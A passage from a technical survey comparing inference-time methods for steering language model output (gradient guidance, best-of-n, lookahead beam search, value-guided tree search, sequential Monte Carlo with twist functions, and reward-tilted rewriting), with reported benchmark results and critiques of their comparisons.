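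They found that an old guidance vector works nearly as well as a new one at positions where the model is confident. But the model predicts each position separately, so filling in two at once can produce a mismatch. *Flow Map Language Models* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that should produce only "new york" or "san diego" but writes "new diego". Guidance makes such mismatches more common. In one test, it raised the average number of incompatible pairs per text from 1.04 to 2.47. In a geometry problem, a guided model that filled in several positions at once wrote 5² instead of 8², and the rest of the solution followed from the error.

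FastGuide computes the guidance once for a group of eight positions, then fills them in one at a time. After each word, it saves time by updating the model's predictions only around that word and the next position to fill. It leaves a position for the next group if the model gives every word there a probability below 0.5. This method made guided generation 2.8 to 4.4 times faster than computing new guidance for every word.

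Lee and colleagues go further and make the whole process continuous. Their model represents a text as a table of numbers, with a row for each position and a column for each word, and turns random noise into text by updating the whole table at each step. They also train a version that can produce the finished text from any stage in a single pass. A classifier scores that text, and the gradient passes back through the model to the current stage. Because the classifier only scores complete texts, it can be trained on ordinary ones. For the discrete diffusion models in the same test, the researchers had to train classifiers on corrupted text.

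With 1,024 steps, this model scored 0.940 for positive sentiment on a separate classifier, against 0.867 and 0.614 for two discrete models. It also led on topic and safety, but not on grammar. Its advantage was much greater with only two steps, when it scored 0.775 for sentiment at a perplexity of 134, while the better discrete model scored 0.384 at a perplexity of about 890. These models have 179 million parameters and the test includes no left-to-right models, so it is unclear whether the approach would compete with steering a larger left-to-right model.

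### Exploiting the scorer

Gradients readily find inputs that a scorer overrates, and a longer draft gives them more numbers to change. The likelihood terms in COLD and ∇-Reasoner limit this by penalising text that the language model finds improbable, and MuCoLa's thresholds end the push for a higher score early. The trial continuations in ∇-Reasoner give less protection, because the same reward model supplies the gradient and scores the result. ∇-Reasoner's accuracy on mathematics is better evidence that the reward gains are real, since whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on the reward model's score. GradCuit has no such protection while it runs, and its search ends if the model wrongly accepts its own answer.

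Thaker and colleagues checked for exploitation with a separate judge, a language model that rated responses from 1 to 5. They drew four responses per prompt and recorded the highest reward. Each cell gives that reward, the judge's rating and the seconds per response for Dream-7B, one of the two diffusion models they tested.

| Method | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | Reward-Bench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1.52 / 3.97 / 10.8 | 4.41 / 4.06 / 6.3 | 2.60 / 4.18 / 5.5 |
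| New guidance for every word | 2.53 / 4.05 / 37.3 | 5.42 / 4.15 / 22.9 | 3.39 / 4.23 / 20.4 |
| FastGuide | 2.08 / 4.02 / 9.6 | 4.70 / 4.04 / 6.2 | 3.25 / 4.19 / 7.3 |

The judge found no sign that guidance damaged the responses, but very little improvement either. Across both models, computing new guidance for every word raised the judge's rating in all six comparisons, but by no more than 0.09 points. FastGuide, the faster method, raised the reward in all six, but the judge rated its responses higher than unguided ones in two, lower in three and the same in one. Most of the improvement in the judge's ratings disappeared with the speed-up.

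## Looking ahead by search and resampling

Gradient-based steering requires a differentiable scorer, so it can't use unit tests for code or rule-based rhyme checkers. Search and resampling work with any scorer because they generate drafts, compare their scores and continue from the better ones.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n writes n complete texts, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. It takes n times as much generation as a single text, plus n calls to the scorer, but the drafts don't depend on each other and can run side by side. If each draft has the attribute with probability p, the chance that at least one does is

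1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table compares plain GPT-2's on-topic rate of 11.1 percent with a much rarer attribute.

| Drafts | p = 11.1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 69.2% | 1.0% |
| 26 | 95.3% | 2.6% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95.0% |

The scorer must then pick out the right draft, which is harder when the attribute is rare. Suppose one draft in a thousand has the attribute and a yes-or-no classifier wrongly accepts one in a hundred of the rest. Among 1,000 drafts, there would be about ten false positives and only one draft with the attribute, and writing more drafts doesn't improve that ratio. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* that increasing the number of drafts, n, can amplify the scorer's errors. One of their rules is to choose the n that maximises a cautious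 estimate of the improvement over the plain model.

Best-of-n scores only finished texts, so it isn't limited to looking one token ahead. But a draft that goes wrong at the third word takes as much compute to generate as a good one.

### Short trial continuations

NeuroLogic A\*esque compares candidates at every token. It takes its name from A\*, a classical search algorithm that ranks each path by its cost so far plus an estimate of the cost still to come. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021), in *NEUROLOGIC A\*esque Decoding*, built it for texts that must contain certain words or phrases. It uses beam search, which keeps several partial texts, extends each one by a token and retains the highest-scoring results. The score is

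log p(text so far) + λ₁ × (share of a required phrase already written) + λ₂ × log(highest probability of a missing phrase in the next ℓ tokens)

To compute the last term, the program generates a trial continuation of ℓ tokens, usually by greedy decoding, and records the probability the model assigns to each missing phrase along the way. This takes about ℓ extra model passes for every candidate it examines. In one example, "summer" is the likelier next word, but the missing word "snow" is more probable after "winter". The lookahead term therefore favours "winter", although "winter" isn't a required word.

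An earlier method, NeuroLogic, runs the same search without the last term. This makes the comparison close to a direct test of the horizon:

| Task | Required content included | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from keywords, plain GPT-2 | 96.7% → 97.1% | 24.7 → 28.6 |
| Sentences from keywords, fine-tuned GPT-2 | 97.7% → 97.8% | 26.7 → 28.2 |
| Questions from keywords, plain GPT-2 | 90.6% → 100% | 11.2 → 14.7 |
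| Descriptions of data tables, fine-tuned GPT-2 | 97.6% → 100% | 47.6 → 49.2 |
| Translation with prescribed terms | 95.1% → 95.8% | 26.5 → 26.7 |

Lookahead helped most with questions, which had to contain every keyword and open with a question word followed by a verb such as "is". In the other tasks, the search without lookahead already included nearly all the required content but often combined the words badly. Given "cut", "piece", "use" and "wood", it produced "Piece of wood used for cutting", while the search with lookahead produced "A man cuts a piece of wood using a circular saw." Lookahead uses more computation, though, and a wider beam for the search without it might have closed part of the gap.

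On the keyword task with fine-tuned GPT-2, looking further ahead improved results up to five to seven tokens, after which they declined. Lu and colleagues think this is because longer continuations are harder to approximate. A single greedy continuation is only one of many ways the text might go on, and it becomes less representative as it gets longer.

### Tree search with a value model

Tree search examines promising continuations more deeply than others. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) guides the search with a value model that developers usually discard after training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO trains the value model alongside the language model to estimate the reward the language model will receive from a given prefix. The language model in this method is therefore already fine-tuned for the attribute, though its weights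 stay fixed during the search.

To choose one token, the program repeats four steps S times:

1. It starts at the current prefix and moves down the tree, each time choosing the token with the highest Q + c × p × √N / (1 + m). Q is the average value found beyond that token, p is the token's probability, N counts visits to the current prefix, m counts visits to the token, and c controls how readily the search tries neglected tokens.
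2. When it reaches a prefix it hasn't examined, it adds that prefix's k most probable next tokens to the tree.
3. The value model scores the new prefix.
4. The program updates the averages along the path.

The program then picks the next token, favouring those it visited most. Each of the S rounds per token takes a pass through both networks, so generation is roughly 2S times slower than plain sampling, although the program can reuse part of the tree for the next token.

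Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to write positive continuations of up to 20 tokens for negative prompts. The perplexities they report are so low that they are probably logarithms.

| Method | Positive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling after PPO | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Best of 50, ranked by the value model | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Best of 50, ranked by the reward classifier | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| Value model applied token by token, k = 10 | 62.5% | 4.94 |
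| Tree search, S = k = 20 | 82.9% | 3.08 |
| Tree search, S = k = 50 | 86.7% | 3.42 |

Tree search beat token-by-token use of the same value model by 24 points, but it also considered five times as many candidates. When both methods used ten candidates and the same sampling temperature, tree search scored between 67.3 and 84.2 percent, depending on how strongly it favoured the language model's most probable tokens, and its advantage was 5 to 22 points. The token-by-token version was also a weak baseline because it chose among the ten candidates by value alone, ignoring their probabilities, which probably explains its poor fluency.

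The comparison with best-of-n is fairer because the two methods use similar amounts of compute. Tree search with 20 rounds takes about 40 model passes per token, compared with 50 for best-of-50. It scored almost 11 points higher than best-of-50 did with the better of the two ways of ranking drafts. The value model was useless for ranking finished drafts, probably because PPO doesn't train it to match the reward of a complete text.

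Even the reward classifier's 72.2 percent is far below the rate the best-of-n formula gives. If every draft had a 52 percent chance of being positive, at least one of 50 drafts would almost certainly be positive. Prompts probably differ widely, with some almost never leading to a positive continuation, so an average rate can badly overstate the benefit of extra drafts.

### Resampling partial texts

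Sequential Monte Carlo writes several texts in parallel and periodically replaces the weak ones with copies of the strong ones. Lew and colleagues had already applied it to language models, using scores that covered the text so far or a few tokens more. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, added twist functions, which are networks trained to estimate how well each partial text will turn out. At each step:

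1. Every partial text s receives a next token w from a proposal distribution q. This can be the frozen model's own distribution or a steered one.
2. The program gives each extended text the weight

   [p(w | s) / q(w | s)] × [ψ(s + w) / ψ(s)]

   where p is the frozen model's probability and ψ is the twist function.
3. It draws a new set of texts from the old one, with replacement, in proportion to the weights.

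The ratio p/q corrects for biased token choices. For example, a token that steering makes four times as likely gets a quarter of the weight. At the last token, the attribute model's score of the finished text replaces ψ(s + w). The intermediate values of ψ then cancel out of the product of all the weights, so with enough texts the method samples from p(x|a) even if the twist function is inaccurate. The ideal twist function for this target is proportional to V.

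In the film-review example, the review ends up positive with probability 0.1 after "superb" and 0.6 after "dull". One-step steering writes "superb" 80 percent of the time, and a token-by-token method then has to continue from it. Suppose instead that one-step steering proposes tokens for two texts, which receive one word each, and the twist function equals V:

| | superb | dull |
|---|---|---|
| Model probability, p | 0.5 | 0.5 |
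| Proposal probability, q | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Correction, p/q | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Change in forecast | 0.1/0.35 = 0.286 | 0.6/0.35 = 1.714 |
| Weight | 0.179 | 4.286 |

Resampling fills each of the two places with the "dull" text 96 percent of the time. This raises the chance of a positive review, averaged over the two places, from 0.35 to 0.58. In a large collection of texts, four fifths would contain "superb" and one fifth "dull", and the weights would change the ratio of "superb" to "dull" to 1 to 6, as the exact next-token rule requires.

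Resampling can copy only existing texts. With two texts, both receive "superb" 64 percent of the time, leaving no better text to copy. The chance that every text receives "superb" falls to 11 percent with ten texts and 1 percent with twenty. Resampling can also discard the better text if the twist function scores only the text so far. If the frozen model proposes the words and the twist function is the classifier's current score, 0.8 for "superb" and 0.2 for "dull", resampling from one text of each kind eliminates "dull" 64 percent of the time.

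Zhao and colleagues train twist functions contrastively, raising ψ for prefixes of texts drawn from the target distribution and lowering it for prefixes to which the current twist function gives too much weight. To compare this with FUDGE's training, they used each twist function to steer generation one token at a time, without resampling, and measured the KL divergence from the target. The divergence was 3.24 with FUDGE's training and 1.11 with contrastive training for toxic stories, and 1.01 and 0.55 for one-star reviews. When the model had to write 15 tokens leading into ten given ones, the divergence was 60.9 with FUDGE's training and 23.9 with contrastive training. This task depends most directly on later text, and the steered output remained far from the target under both methods.

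A good forecast can make resampling unnecessary. In another test, a small story model had to produce stories that a classifier rated more than 99 percent likely to be toxic. Drafting stories and discarding the failures could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. The method needed resampling to come close to the target when the frozen model proposed the tokens. With the twist function guiding the tokens, it came close using orders of magnitude fewer texts, and resampling made no noticeable difference.

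Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*. With a perfect forecast, a suitable algorithm needs only one text. But if the frozen model proposes the tokens and the forecast only sets the weights, the number of texts must grow at least as fast as the square root of the length. With imperfect forecasts, their guarantee requires four times as many texts when the length doubles.

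They also compared resampling 32 partial solutions with best of 32 on mathematics problems, and resampling was more accurate on most of them. Surprisingly, larger forecast errors often accompanied higher accuracy, so sampling faithfully from the target apparently doesn't guarantee correct answers.

### Trial continuations instead of training

Rollouts can replace a trained twist function. Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, keep 16 partial texts and weight them by a reward for the text so far. After resampling, the program tries to improve low-scoring duplicates by rewriting their last block of tokens. It writes two trial continuations from the old version and two from the new one, and their rewards affect whether it accepts the change. These are the percentages that Qwen2.5-7B solved:

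| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Best-of-n, ranked by the model's own likelihood | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.2 |
| Resampling by the reward so far | 71.0 | 78.7 | 32.3 |
| Resampling with rewriting and trial continuations | 79.0 | 87.8 | 38.4 |

The last two rows differ by 6 to 9 points, but the comparison removes rewriting and trial continuations together, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from looking ahead. Best-of-n was also at a disadvantage because it ranked programs by likelihood, while the resampling methods ran unit tests. On 82 of the programming tasks, best-of-n stopped improving at 73 percent after 16 drafts, while the full method reached 94 percent at about 144,000 tokens per problem. Best-of-n might have kept improving if it had ranked its drafts using the same tests.

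### Rewriting the end of a finished text

Energy-based decoding, from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, keeps one complete text and repeatedly rewrites its ending. Its target is a reward-tilted distribution, p(x) × exp(βA(x)), where A is the reward measured in standard deviations from the average of the initial drafts. The procedure is:

1. The frozen model writes four drafts, and a reward model selects the best.
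2. The program cuts the text at a random block boundary, and the frozen model writes a new ending from there.
3. The reward model scores the complete new text. The program accepts it with probability min(1, exp(β × (A_new − A_old))).
4. The program repeats the cutting and rewriting 12 times.

This is a simple form of the Metropolis–Hastings test. Because the new ending comes from the frozen model itself, its likelihood cancels out of the formula, leaving only the rewards. With the default β of 3.5, the program always accepts an improvement and accepts a text one standard deviation worse about 3 percent of the time. If the film review has gone wrong after "superb", the model can write "dull" instead only if the cut comes before that word.

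The cancellation requires the choice of cut to be independent of the text. But the program divides the current text into 12 blocks, so the possible cuts depend on its length. The sampler is probably approximate, then, when a new ending changes the length. Even an exact sampler would not be guaranteed to converge in 12 rewrites.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the method raised accuracy from 55.8 to 72.0 percent in mathematics and from 41.5 to 62.2 percent in programming. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of instruction following, from 8.8 to 44.5. Both are base models, which often continue a question instead of answering it, so there is much room for a reward model to improve their output.

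Wang and colleagues compared their method with plain sampling and with a slower sampler that uses no reward, but not with best-of-n at equal computation. A random cut replaces about half the text on average, so four drafts and 12 rewrites take roughly as much computation as ten drafts. This matches the measured times for Qwen2.5-7B, which were 94 seconds per question with their method and 10 with plain sampling. An equal comparison would therefore use best-of-ten with the same reward model. In the tuning experiments, accuracy stopped rising after 12 rewrites but was highest with 25 initial drafts, which suggests that independent drafts contribute a good deal to the accuracy.

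*Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampler that keeps a chain of partial texts of increasing length. The sampler repeatedly proposes to extend a shorter text by one block and cut a block from its longer neighbour, so new openings can keep developing into finished texts. The framework allows reward-tilted targets, but the experiments only sharpen the model's own distribution on mathematics problems. The paper reports better scaling than best-of-n but doesn't test the sampler on attributes.

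### Search or a trained forecast

Search works better when a program can score finished texts well but can only roughly predict the scores of unfinished ones, as in the dialogue test by Rashid and colleagues. It usually takes more computation, but using the predictions to choose among blocks of text, as in Controlled Decoding, can reduce that computation.

Rare attributes, such as the toxic stories, favour a trained forecast, provided that training can find enough successes.

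For common attributes, the choice between search and a forecast depends on how often the forecast will be used. Generating the 10 million passages behind FUDGE's topic guide would take as much compute as answering about 385,000 requests with 26 drafts each, which would give each request a 95 percent chance of an on-topic passage. Search takes less compute for a target needed only a few times, while a forecast takes less for one that a service applies to every request.

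Training the language model itself is a third option, and it can match search while using much less computation to generate text. In the sentiment test by Liu and colleagues, after much longer PPO training, 86.3 percent of plain samples were positive, almost the same as with tree search, though the text was less fluent. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 78.5 percent of problems after reinforcement learning and 78.2 percent with the resampling method of Markovic-Voronov and colleagues. On programming, which that training didn't cover, the model scored 85.4 percent with resampling and 53.7 percent after reinforcement learning.

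The methods also differ in how long the user waits to see text. Token-by-token guidance and tree search can both show text as they generate it, though tree search is slower. Best-of-n and energy-based decoding can't show any until they have chosen a complete text. Extra processors shorten the wait for best-of-n by generating candidates in parallel, but energy-based decoding has to finish each rewrite before starting the next.
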